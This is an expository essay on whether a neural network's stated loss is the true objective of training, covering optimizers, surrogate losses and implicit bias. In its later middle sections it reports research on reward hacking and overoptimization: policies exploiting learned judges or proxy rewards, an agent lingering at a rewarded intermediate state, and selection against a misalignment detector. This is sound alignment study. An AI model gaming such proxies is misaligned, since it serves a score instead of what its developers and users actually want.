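# Whether the stated loss function is the actual objective of training

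## The loss, the optimizer and the training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. A computer runs the network on examples, computes a number that measures how badly the network did (the loss), changes the parameters slightly in a way that should lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers usually say they trained the model to minimize a particular formula for the loss. The question is whether minimizing that formula was the actual objective of training.

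The answer seems obvious from ordinary vocabulary, in which the loss function is the objective by definition. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is a Loss Function?* gives "objective function" as another name for the loss function. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses the same phrase for whatever function one sets out to minimize.

Descriptions of real training runs include more than a loss. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical description: "We optimize target-token cross-entropy with Adam". Cross-entropy is the loss, and Adam is a rule for changing the parameters. The paper also reports a learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of four million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), two passes through the data, and a weight decay of 0.01, which pulls parameters toward zero. Changing any of these settings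 produces a different network, even though the cross-entropy formula stays the same. The dispute is over whether the settings are only means of pursuing an objective that the formula defines, or whether they help define the objective.

The stated loss is the formula that developers say training minimizes. The computed loss is the number that the training code evaluates and differentiates, and it may not match the stated loss. The objective of training is whatever the training process can properly be said to aim at, if anything.

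### One step of gradient descent

For a network that predicts a number, a common loss on one example is half the squared difference between the output and the correct value, so an output of 5 gives a loss of 2 if the correct value is 3. Language models mostly use cross-entropy. At each point in a text, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if it was one. The average loss over examples is a single number, L(w), that depends on the parameters w.

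The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone went up a little. Together the entries point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the opposite way:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. Suppose there is only one parameter, w, and the loss is ½(w−3)², which is lowest at w = 3. The gradient is w−3. At w = 0 the gradient is −3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new value of w is 0 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.3. The loss drops from 4.5 to about 3.65. The next step moves w to 0.57, and every step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 3.

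When a model has more than one parameter, moving straight down the gradient is only one of many ways to lower the loss. Weissmann gives a short proof. Moving a small distance α in a direction d changes the loss by roughly α times the product ∇L·d, so any direction for which that product is negative lowers the loss if α is small enough. At a typical point, half of all directions do. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine where the parameters go next. That also depends on the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent moves straight down the gradient. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so that parameters with small gradients can move about as far as parameters with large ones. Muon, a newer rule, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit instead of rescaling its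 entries one by one.

### Batches

Computing the gradient over all the data for every step would be far too slow for a large model. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data, called a batch. Developers almost always train with SGD or a relative of it such as Adam. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) notes that they almost never use gradient descent on the full data, although it is the conceptual basis for the other methods.

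The toy loss can show the difference between gradient descent and SGD if we use two training examples, one with correct value 2 and the other with correct value 4. The average of ½(w−2)² and ½(w−4)² is ½(w−3)² plus a constant, so the full gradient is the same as before. SGD picks one of the two examples at random for each step. From w = 0 it moves to 0.2 or to 0.4, which is 0.3 on average. This average matches the gradient descent step, and the random variation around it is called gradient noise.

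At w = 3, the full gradient is zero, so gradient descent would stop, but SGD moves to 2.9 or 3.1 and never settles. In the long run it hovers around 3 at a typical distance (standard deviation) of about 0.23, or about 0.07 with a learning rate of 0.01. The loss formula is the same at both learning rates, but the learning rate affects how far from 3 the parameter is likely to be when training stops. Developers commonly shrink the learning rate toward the end of training, which reduces the hovering. In this example the hovering causes only a little imprecision, because there is a single best value to hover around.

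### Very small steps, and curvature

Gradient descent moves in jumps. If one makes the learning rate smaller and smaller while taking proportionally more steps, the jumps merge into a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys the equation

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Along this curve the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², minus the squared length of the gradient, so it can never go up. If any process deserves the description "it descends the loss", gradient flow does. In the toy example it reaches w ≈ 1.90 at t = 1. Ten actual steps with learning rate 0.1 cover the same stretch of t and reach 1.95, which is close but not the same place.

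How far real steps stray from gradient flow depends on how sharply the loss curves. With one parameter, the measure of curvature is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use the simplest possible case, the loss ½Sx², whose curvature is S everywhere. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Take η = 0.1:

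| Curvature S | Each step multiplies x by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | x shrinks smoothly toward 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | x jumps past 0 each time but still shrinks |
| 25 | −1.5 | x jumps past 0 and ends up farther away each time |

The dividing line is S = 2/η, here 20. Above it every step follows the gradient faithfully and every step makes the loss worse.

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, one for each pair of parameters. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. One steep direction is enough to make gradient descent diverge. For the loss ½(25x² + y²), the sharpness is 25, and with η = 0.1 the y-coordinate converges to zero while the x-coordinate grows in magnitude at every step.

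*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) summarizes the classical theory, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step as long as the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Gradient descent on neural networks tends to operate right at this limit, in a regime that researchers call the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues find that most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises in this regime.

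### Training data and new data

People train networks to perform well on new examples, but the training loss is an average over only the examples they have collected. The expected loss is the average over everything the source of the data might produce. A lookup table that stores every training answer has a training loss of zero and can be useless on anything new. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) treats minimizing the expected loss as the ideal, but says this is unattainable without complete knowledge of the data's distribution, so in practice people minimize an estimate of it.

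It can be unclear whether a run descends the training loss or the expected loss, because the code can be the same in both cases. If the run passes repeatedly over a fixed data set, the batch gradients average out to the gradient of the training loss. If it draws fresh text for every batch, each batch is also a fair sample from the source, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss.

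Large networks can usually fit their training data in many different ways, with different behavior on new inputs. Knowing that a network minimized the training loss therefore does not tell us which of these solutions it learned. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer affects which solution training finds, and that developers should choose an optimizer partly for that reason.

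### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The discussion so far has considered one loss and one data set, but training a current language model takes several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such sequence in unusual detail. The base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens that lean toward mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained further on long documents. To turn it into a reasoning model, the team trained it to imitate worked answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. For the larger model, all of this took about 56 days on 1,024 processors.

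The stages differ in where the training signal comes from. In pretraining it comes from existing text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this "the statistical objective minimized during pretraining".

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward may come from a second network trained on human preferences, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct, as in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

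Some of the decisions that shaped Olmo 3 don't appear in any loss formula. For the larger model, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel, merged the resulting models, and used evaluations to decide which version to keep. In the later stages, they ran each step several times with different learning rates and other settings. These decisions are part of "the training process" if the term covers everything that led from random parameters to the released model, rather than only the inner loop of gradient steps. In that broader sense, the stated loss covers a smaller share of the process.

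Whether the loss is the actual objective matters because people draw conclusions about models from it. Kalai and colleagues argue from cross-entropy alone, without considering the learning rate, noise or Adam, that a pretrained model should be roughly calibrated. Suppose the model gave too much total probability to the texts it rates as likely. Scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so the model is not yet at a minimum, and further training should correct the error if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Pretrained models, including the pretrained GPT-4, are often calibrated, as the argument predicts, while models that have gone through reinforcement learning may not be. Reasoning from the loss suits this case because correcting this kind of miscalibration directly lowers the loss. The same reasoning cannot be used to predict which of two networks training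 will favor if they have the same loss but differ in some other respect.

### What the objective might be

There are at least six answers to the question of what a training process aims at.

- It aims at lowering the computed loss, and the optimizer and its settings are better or worse means of doing so.
- It aims at lowering a modified loss, a different function whose smooth descent matches the optimizer's real path more closely, such as the computed loss plus a penalty on the squared length of its gradient.
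- It aims at a probability distribution over parameters, so that a finished network is a random draw and not an attempt at the single best setting.
- It aims at what the developers want, which they may write down without mentioning any loss; Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, do this for the models of the AI company Anthropic, while conceding that its training methods are "imperfect and imprecise".
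- It has several of these objectives, and which one is relevant depends on the stage of training or on what one is trying to explain.
- It has none: training is a physical process that changes numbers, and its "objective" is a figure of speech.

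## The stated loss, the computed loss and what developers want

In arguments about the objective of training, "loss" can refer to the code, the formula or the developers' wishes. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, separates four things that people mean by it:

- a physical computation, meaning the numbers that a machine calculates during a run (the computed loss);
- a mathematical function, such as cross-entropy in the abstract, about which one can prove theorems (the stated loss is usually one of these);
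- a representation of a goal, as when someone wishes for a loss that is "aligned with" writing good novels;
- something an agent wants, as in the claim that a trained model is trying to get a low loss.

Turner would stop saying that a loss represents a goal, because it is unclear what this claims. Someone who says that a loss perfectly represents the goal of writing good novels might mean that a model can get a low computed loss only by writing a good novel. They might mean that good novels are the only minimum in one of many possible idealizations of the learning problem. Or they might mean that training a certain network with this loss produces a model that writes good novels on request, which also depends on the data and the training setup. Turner would rather people say how they want the model to think and act, and then argue separately that a given loss would produce such a model. He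 accepts "an agent that wants low loss" as shorthand if the speaker explains what the agent wants, since a model that wants a low number in a memory register is different from one that wants its predictions to come true.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that it is still useful to ask whether a badly behaved model would get a high loss, because SGD should eventually correct behavior that does. If all bad behavior gets a high loss, the remaining worries are that optimization gets stuck or that a failure causes damage before SGD can correct it. Christiano also asked Turner to show that his way of thinking better predicts the behavior of existing language models.

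Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, mostly agreed with Turner. He wrote that a brainstem circuit that rewards sweet tastes doesn't want anything; it turns inputs into outputs. But a programmer who hopes for a system that does X can fail in two ways. The reward may fire when the system does something other than X, or it may fire correctly while the system picks up some other motive. Turner would describe the first failure as rewarding the wrong action. Byrnes thinks it is fair to say that a reward based on outward behavior represents the programmer's intention if it fires exactly when the system does X, because replacing it with another such reward could only make things worse.

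I think Byrnes's version survives Turner's objection because people can check it case by case without knowing what the network will learn. They can look for two outcomes where the developers prefer the one with the higher computed loss.

### When the code departs from the formula

Ordinary details of the code can make the computed loss differ from the stated one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) describe a case in which they used reinforcement learning to train language models to judge which of two stories is better. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, and another 1 if most of the model's verdicts on that pair were right whichever story came first. On paper, the bonus rewards consistency.

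The training code, however, rescaled the rewards before using them. For each prompt, it took the rewards for the model's eight verdicts, subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, the rewards without the bonus are 1 and 0, which rescale to about 0.58 for correct verdicts and −1.73 for wrong ones. With the bonus, the rewards are 2 and 0, which rescale to the same values. The bonus therefore cancels out, except for a tiny difference caused by a constant that prevents division by zero. Anyone who read only the reward formula would think the training had an aim that in fact had practically no effect on any update.

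The same project's code for training story-writing models left the last token of each story out of the loss, although the stated formula covers the whole story. In both cases the computed loss has the better claim to be the objective, because training used it to update the parameters.

### Surrogate losses

Developers often knowingly choose a loss that differs from what they want. A developer building a classifier may care only about accuracy, the share of answers that are right. But a tiny change to a parameter almost never flips an answer, so the gradient of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere. Finding the most accurate classifier by other means is computationally intractable for many kinds of model, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. Developers therefore usually train classifiers to minimize cross-entropy, also called log loss.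 A loss that stands in for another quantity is called a surrogate loss.

The surrogate and the target can disagree about which model is better. Take ten questions with two possible answers each:

| | Probability given to the right answer | Mean log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 on all ten | 0.673 | 100% |
| Model B | 0.99 on eight, 0.4 on two | 0.191 | 80% |

Model B is far better by log loss and worse by accuracy. Training that lowers log loss could therefore move from A to B and get two fewer answers right. Log loss still measures something real. A gambler who bets all their money on each question at even odds, split between the two answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, would multiply their money by about 1.2 using model A and about 151 using model B.

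A low enough log loss guarantees high accuracy, though a moderate one guarantees little. If a model picks the wrong answer, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that question is at least 0.693. The error rate therefore can't exceed the mean log loss divided by 0.693. This bound allows model A up to nine errors in ten answers and model B up to two, and it allows none if the mean loss is below 0.069.

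Bartlett and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to questions whose answers are uncertain. Suppose that, for some input, the first of two classes is correct 70% of the time. The lowest possible expected log loss is 0.611, which a model gets by answering 0.7. Among predictions that don't favor the first class, the lowest is 0.693. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if there is a gap of this kind for every probability other than one half, so that leaning the wrong way always costs something. (This is different from the calibration of a language model's probabilities.) For any such loss, they prove that

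ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any classifier could reach. The function ψ depends on the surrogate and is zero only at zero, so pushing the surrogate all the way to its minimum also pushes the error rate to its minimum.

For log loss, ψ(θ) is roughly θ²/2 when θ is small. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error, and lowering that limit to 2 points requires cutting the excess loss a hundredfold. Bartlett and colleagues show that some data distributions almost reach the limit. Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that a similar square-root relationship holds for smooth surrogates in general.

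The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function and that the expected loss is known. A real network has a fixed architecture and a finite training set. If no setting of its parameters gets close to the ideal classifier, the setting with the lowest log loss may not be the one with the fewest errors. Zhong develops bounds that compare a model only with others of its own kind, but these include extra terms for what that kind of model can't achieve. Zhong also shows that the convex surrogates in common use have no useful guarantee of this type when developers want answers that stay correct under any small change to the input.

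### Losses that stand in for human judgment

Accuracy and log loss at least score the same predictions against the same answers. A language model's next-token loss scores how well it predicts existing text, but its users want help with their own problems. Where the text repeats a common misconception, a model gets a lower loss by predicting the misconception, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so an improvement that matters a lot to a doctor may barely change it. If one token in a hundred comes from medical text and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 2, the overall loss falls by only 0.01. Classification calibration doesn't help, because it connects a loss to the error rate, and usefulness isn't the error rate of next-token prediction. Turner's later post *Dreams of AI alignment* lists "trained to predict" among phrases that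 can mislead people about what a model does.

To make a language model more useful, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model can pick up accidental patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training against such a model for too long can make answers worse while their scores rise, which researchers call overoptimization.

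Raychev and colleagues tested this with stories. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Gold, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story in each pair with more votes. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and they used it in place of human readers. They then trained smaller judge models on Gold's choices and used each judge to train a model that writes stories. The writer model produced two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and the update made the chosen story more probable relative to the other. Every ten steps, Gold compared the writer model's stories with others, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess.

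When the writer and judge each had 4 billion parameters and the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict, the writer's Gold rating reached 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of Gold's comparisons between the two. A writer trained by an off-the-shelf judge was slightly ahead at that step, at 542.

The gold rating is also a proxy. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning produced writers with higher peak ratings than reasoning judges did in seven of eight comparisons, including a peak of 961 in the 4-billion-parameter setup. But 94% of the stories from that peak opened with the same line, which few readers would want. A different large model compared stories by writers trained with each kind of judge, and it picked those from the non-reasoning judges' writers in only 42 of 80 cases. The experiment shows that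 optimizing against one learned judge can lower the score from another, but it is weaker evidence about human readers.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the achievable gain as growing with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the model fits their experiments well. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, that square root rises by only 40%.

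Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies (ways of choosing actions) that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Suppose a person wants a robot to clean three rooms and values them equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If policies may act at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This standard is strict, because a proxy fails it if any change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even though training may never find that change.

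*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a case where training against the proxy leads directly to the harmful trade. The example has three states. An agent starts in a common state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching an intermediate state with reward −1. One more move takes it to the goal, which has a large reward, and from there it returns to the common state.

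Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100. An agent that always tries to move on earns 19 about every 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1, because people value being on the way to the goal. Under the learned reward, always trying to move on earns 21 about every 102 steps, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 on every step. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, between a state's reward and its long-run value leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

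Standard reward learning can cause the mixing. It assumes that people compare two stretches of behavior only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what is likely to come next. If they do, and they compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward with unlimited data equals each state's long-run value plus a constant. The reward model has then minimized its loss perfectly, so a better optimizer wouldn't fix the mistake, which is in the assumption behind the loss.

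The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than their definition, but they point to a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder, a step toward the key it needed, and stayed there.

### Choosing among runs and checkpoints

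Training on the computed loss produces many candidate networks, from different runs, settings and checkpoints (copies of the network saved during a run). Developers compare them on held-out data, which wasn't used to compute the gradients, and release the one that scores best, which may not be the last one trained. Early stopping, which means ending a run when its held-out score stops improving, is one version of this. In another, the Olmo 3 team used evaluations to choose between midtrained models. Someone who selected among versions of the story writer above by Gold's ratings would keep the one rated 803, even though the updates came from the smaller judge's verdicts.

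This second criterion can only choose from what the first one produced. If scores across runs follow a bell curve, the best of 50 independent runs will on average score about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. This can matter a great deal when runs differ widely, but without gradient descent, no realistic number of random draws would produce a working language model. If the runs differ only by luck on the test, the top-scoring run is no better than the others.

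A developer who picks the judge with the best held-out score can also end up with a worse writer. Raychev and colleagues saved a judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a writer. The version that agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs produced a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

People disagree about whether selecting models with a test differs in kind from training on it. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues by analogy that it does. Someone who asks people to translate a phrase into French, and takes the first who can, finds a French speaker. Bob advertises a million pounds for anyone who can say a certain sentence in French, and the first passer-by gets ChatGPT to translate it. Training on a test is like Bob's advertisement, because it creates ways to pass that have nothing to do with what the test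 is for. The post concedes that selection may still achieve little. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions the sharp line between alignment proxies and ordinary training losses, since ordinary losses already contain many partial proxies for alignment.

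The held-out score can affect which network developers release, and the computed loss matters for the same reason. One could still say that the score belongs to the people who use training and not to the training process, because it never enters an update, and deleting the evaluation code would leave every checkpoint of a fixed-length run unchanged. But human involvement doesn't settle whether the score is part of training, because a script can launch fifty runs overnight and keep the best one unattended. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats weight updates, selection among a model's outputs and revision of its prompts as three ways of optimizing against a score, all of which can exploit the same scoring errors. In one case, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary,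 while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

The better answer depends on what one is trying to explain. The held-out score helps explain why developers released one network rather than another they had trained, but not why a network changed between two checkpoints, unless someone used the score to adjust the run in between. This distinction weakens over successive runs, because developers also use held-out scores to choose the loss for the next run.

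## How training chooses among solutions that fit equally well

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little the training loss determines about performance on new data. They took CIFAR10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes), replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard image classifiers on it without changing the settings. One classifier, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images but got 9.78% of the test images right, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but it got 85.75% of the test images right.

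So this network can memorize meaningless labels. Some settings of its parameters almost certainly fit all the true training labels but do no better than chance on the test images. One could look for them by giving the test images random labels and adding them to the training set. These settings would have about as low a loss on the original training set as the ones SGD finds, yet SGD doesn't end up at them.

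Classical theory explains good performance on new data by the simplicity of the available models, since a simple model is unlikely to fit the data by accident. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this explanation fails for a class of models that can fit random labels, because such a class isn't simple. Extra terms in the loss don't explain much either. Adding weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. The architecture matters much more. A plain network with three hidden layers also fit the training images perfectly, but its test accuracy was only 52.39%.

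Whatever leads training to good solutions rather than bad ones must come from the network's structure, the training procedure, or both. Researchers call a preference an implicit bias when it comes from the procedure rather than from any term in the loss.

### One equation, two answers

Suppose a model has two parameters and one training example, which it fits whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is zero at every point on that line, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

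If r is the error w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, the gradient is (r, 2r), so gradient descent can only move along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, it goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and approaches (1, 2). The line of solutions is perpendicular to this direction, so (1, 2) is the solution closest to the start. Because the start is the origin, (1, 2) also has the smallest Euclidean norm (the ordinary length, √(w₁² + w₂²)) of all the solutions. From (3, 0), gradient descent would reach (3.4, 0.8), the solution closest to (3, 0).

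Zhang and colleagues give the same argument for linear models with many parameters. Each SGD update is a multiple of one example's inputs, so if the parameters start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of the examples' inputs. Only one such sum fits all the labels exactly, and it has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the exact fits.

Adam follows a different path. If we ignore its running averages, it divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign. This simplified rule, called sign descent, moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. In the example, both parameters increase equally, along (1, 1), until they reach the line at (5/3, 5/3). The steps have to shrink over time, or the parameters would keep moving back and forth across the line.

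This solution has the smallest possible largest entry. If neither entry is above m, then w₁ + 2w₂ is at most 3m, and since that sum must equal 5, m must be at least 5/3. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves the general version for a linear model with one training example.

| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | (1, 2) | (1.67, 1.67) |
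| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean norm | 2.24 | 2.36 |
| Largest entry | 2 | 1.67 |
| Output for the new input (1, 0) | 1 | 1.67 |

The loss can't explain the difference in the last row, because it is zero in both columns.

The solution also depends on how the model is parameterized, not just on the optimizer. Suppose a programmer stores w₂ as 3v and trains w₁ and v. The model can compute exactly the same functions as before, but gradient descent from zero now ends at w₁ ≈ 0.14 and w₂ ≈ 2.43. It still finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but now that is the norm of (w₁, v). "The implicit bias of gradient descent" therefore has a definite meaning only when the parameterization is specified.

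A small norm also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues directly computed the minimum-norm fit of a kernel model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

### When there is no minimum

A classifier's log loss can have no minimizer, unlike the loss in the example above, which had too many. Suppose a model answers yes to an input (x₁, x₂) when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and it is trained to answer yes to (1, 2). The loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = w₁ + 2w₂. Raising u always lowers the loss, so no finite parameters minimize it.

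Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2) forever, and sign descent moves them in the direction (1, 1) forever. The loss tends to zero in both cases, but on the new input (3, −2) the first model outputs no, because 3 − 4 is negative, and the second outputs yes, because 3 − 2 is positive.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out what gradient descent does with many examples. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear model classifies every training example correctly. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. They prove that for any starting point and any small enough learning rate,

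w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

Here t is the number of steps, and ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin of any example as large as possible for weights of a given length.

This happens because each example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially with its margin. Once the weights are large enough to give one example a margin of 10 and another a margin of 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights. The weights also grow without limit, so the starting point stops mattering, unlike with squared loss, where its effect is permanent.

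The direction of the weights settles very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one has fallen only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. Soudry and colleagues saw similar behavior in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply there. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The validation loss meanwhile rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier.

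"Minimizing the loss" is ambiguous here. If it means driving the loss toward its lower limit of zero, gradient descent does so, but so would scaling up any separating direction, so this doesn't explain the choice of the maximum-margin direction. It could also mean finding the lowest loss available at a given weight length. That picks out the maximum margin as the length grows, but the loss formula doesn't specify how to measure length. If length is measured by the largest entry, sign descent's answer in the example above is the right one.

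The direction depends on the loss as well as the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues report that losses with much heavier tails than the exponential, such as polynomial ones, don't lead to the maximum margin. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Position* also reports their finding that margins in image classifiers kept growing after the classifiers had fit the training set.

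### AdamW and Muon

Most language model training uses AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, although Muon is becoming more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon or a variant of it. With both optimizers, weight decay changes which problem training solves.

With plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights a little at each step is the same as adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ is the strength of the decay. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately, after it has rescaled the gradient. If we again simplify Adam to sign descent, the update is

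w_new = w − η (sign(gradient) + λw)

The sign term can push a parameter outward with a force of at most 1, while weight decay pulls it back with a force of λ|w|. Beyond |w| = 1/λ, the pull is always stronger than the push, so the weights all end up between −1/λ and 1/λ.

In the two-parameter example with λ = 1, sign descent settles at (1, 1), the point in the box with the lowest loss, which is 2. Gradient descent with the same λ settles at (0.83, 1.67), where the loss is about 0.35. The two methods therefore solve different problems, even though both use squared loss with weight decay 1.

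Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove this for AdamW itself. If a run on the full data set converges, it converges to a point where no small move within the box would lower the loss to first order (a KKT point). The theorem requires that the learning rates never increase and have an infinite sum, and that Adam's average of gradients has a memory no longer than that of its average of squared gradients. If the loss is convex, the limit is the lowest-loss point in the box.

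Xie and Li tested the bound on a small transformer, trained on full batches with λ set to 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within 1/λ for several choices of Adam's two memory settings. It exceeded 1/λ with the common defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, because the learning rate was too high for the bound to hold. Xie and Li also think weights are unlikely to reach the bound when gradient noise is large, as it often is in practice.

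The box can also be too big to matter. With the weight decay of 0.01 in the long-context recipe, it would allow weights of up to 100, far larger than typical weights in a language model. Inside the box, the theorem only requires the gradient to be zero, so it doesn't determine which zero-loss solution training reaches. In the two-parameter example with λ = 0.1, the box contains both (1, 2) and (5/3, 5/3), but the run ends at (5/3, 5/3) from any starting point. Sign descent always gives the two parameters the same push, so only the decay affects the difference between them, and it shrinks that difference to zero.

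Muon has a similar constraint for whole matrices. It replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same directions but equal strength in each. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with weight decay converges, under certain conditions, to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping each matrix's spectral norm at or below 1/λ. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch any vector. Their proof covers noisy batch gradients but assumes that Muon equalizes the strengths exactly. They state that optimizers of this family "do not minimize the original loss function" when they use this kind of weight decay. The constraint disappears without weight decay.

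Some researchers treat weight decay's effect on the training objective as a defect. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) proposes a modified decay meant to keep the practical benefits while optimizing the original objective. This assumes that ordinary AdamW and Muon runs optimize something other than the stated loss.

In practice, Muon equalizes the strengths only approximately, using a few rounds of a polynomial, and it first divides the gradient by its norm plus a tiny constant, usually 0.0000001. Earlier work had found that in linear classification, exact Muon tends to the direction with the largest margin for a given spectral norm. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these details make practical Muon without weight decay tend instead to the direction with the largest margin for a given Frobenius norm (the matrix version of Euclidean length), as gradient descent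 does.

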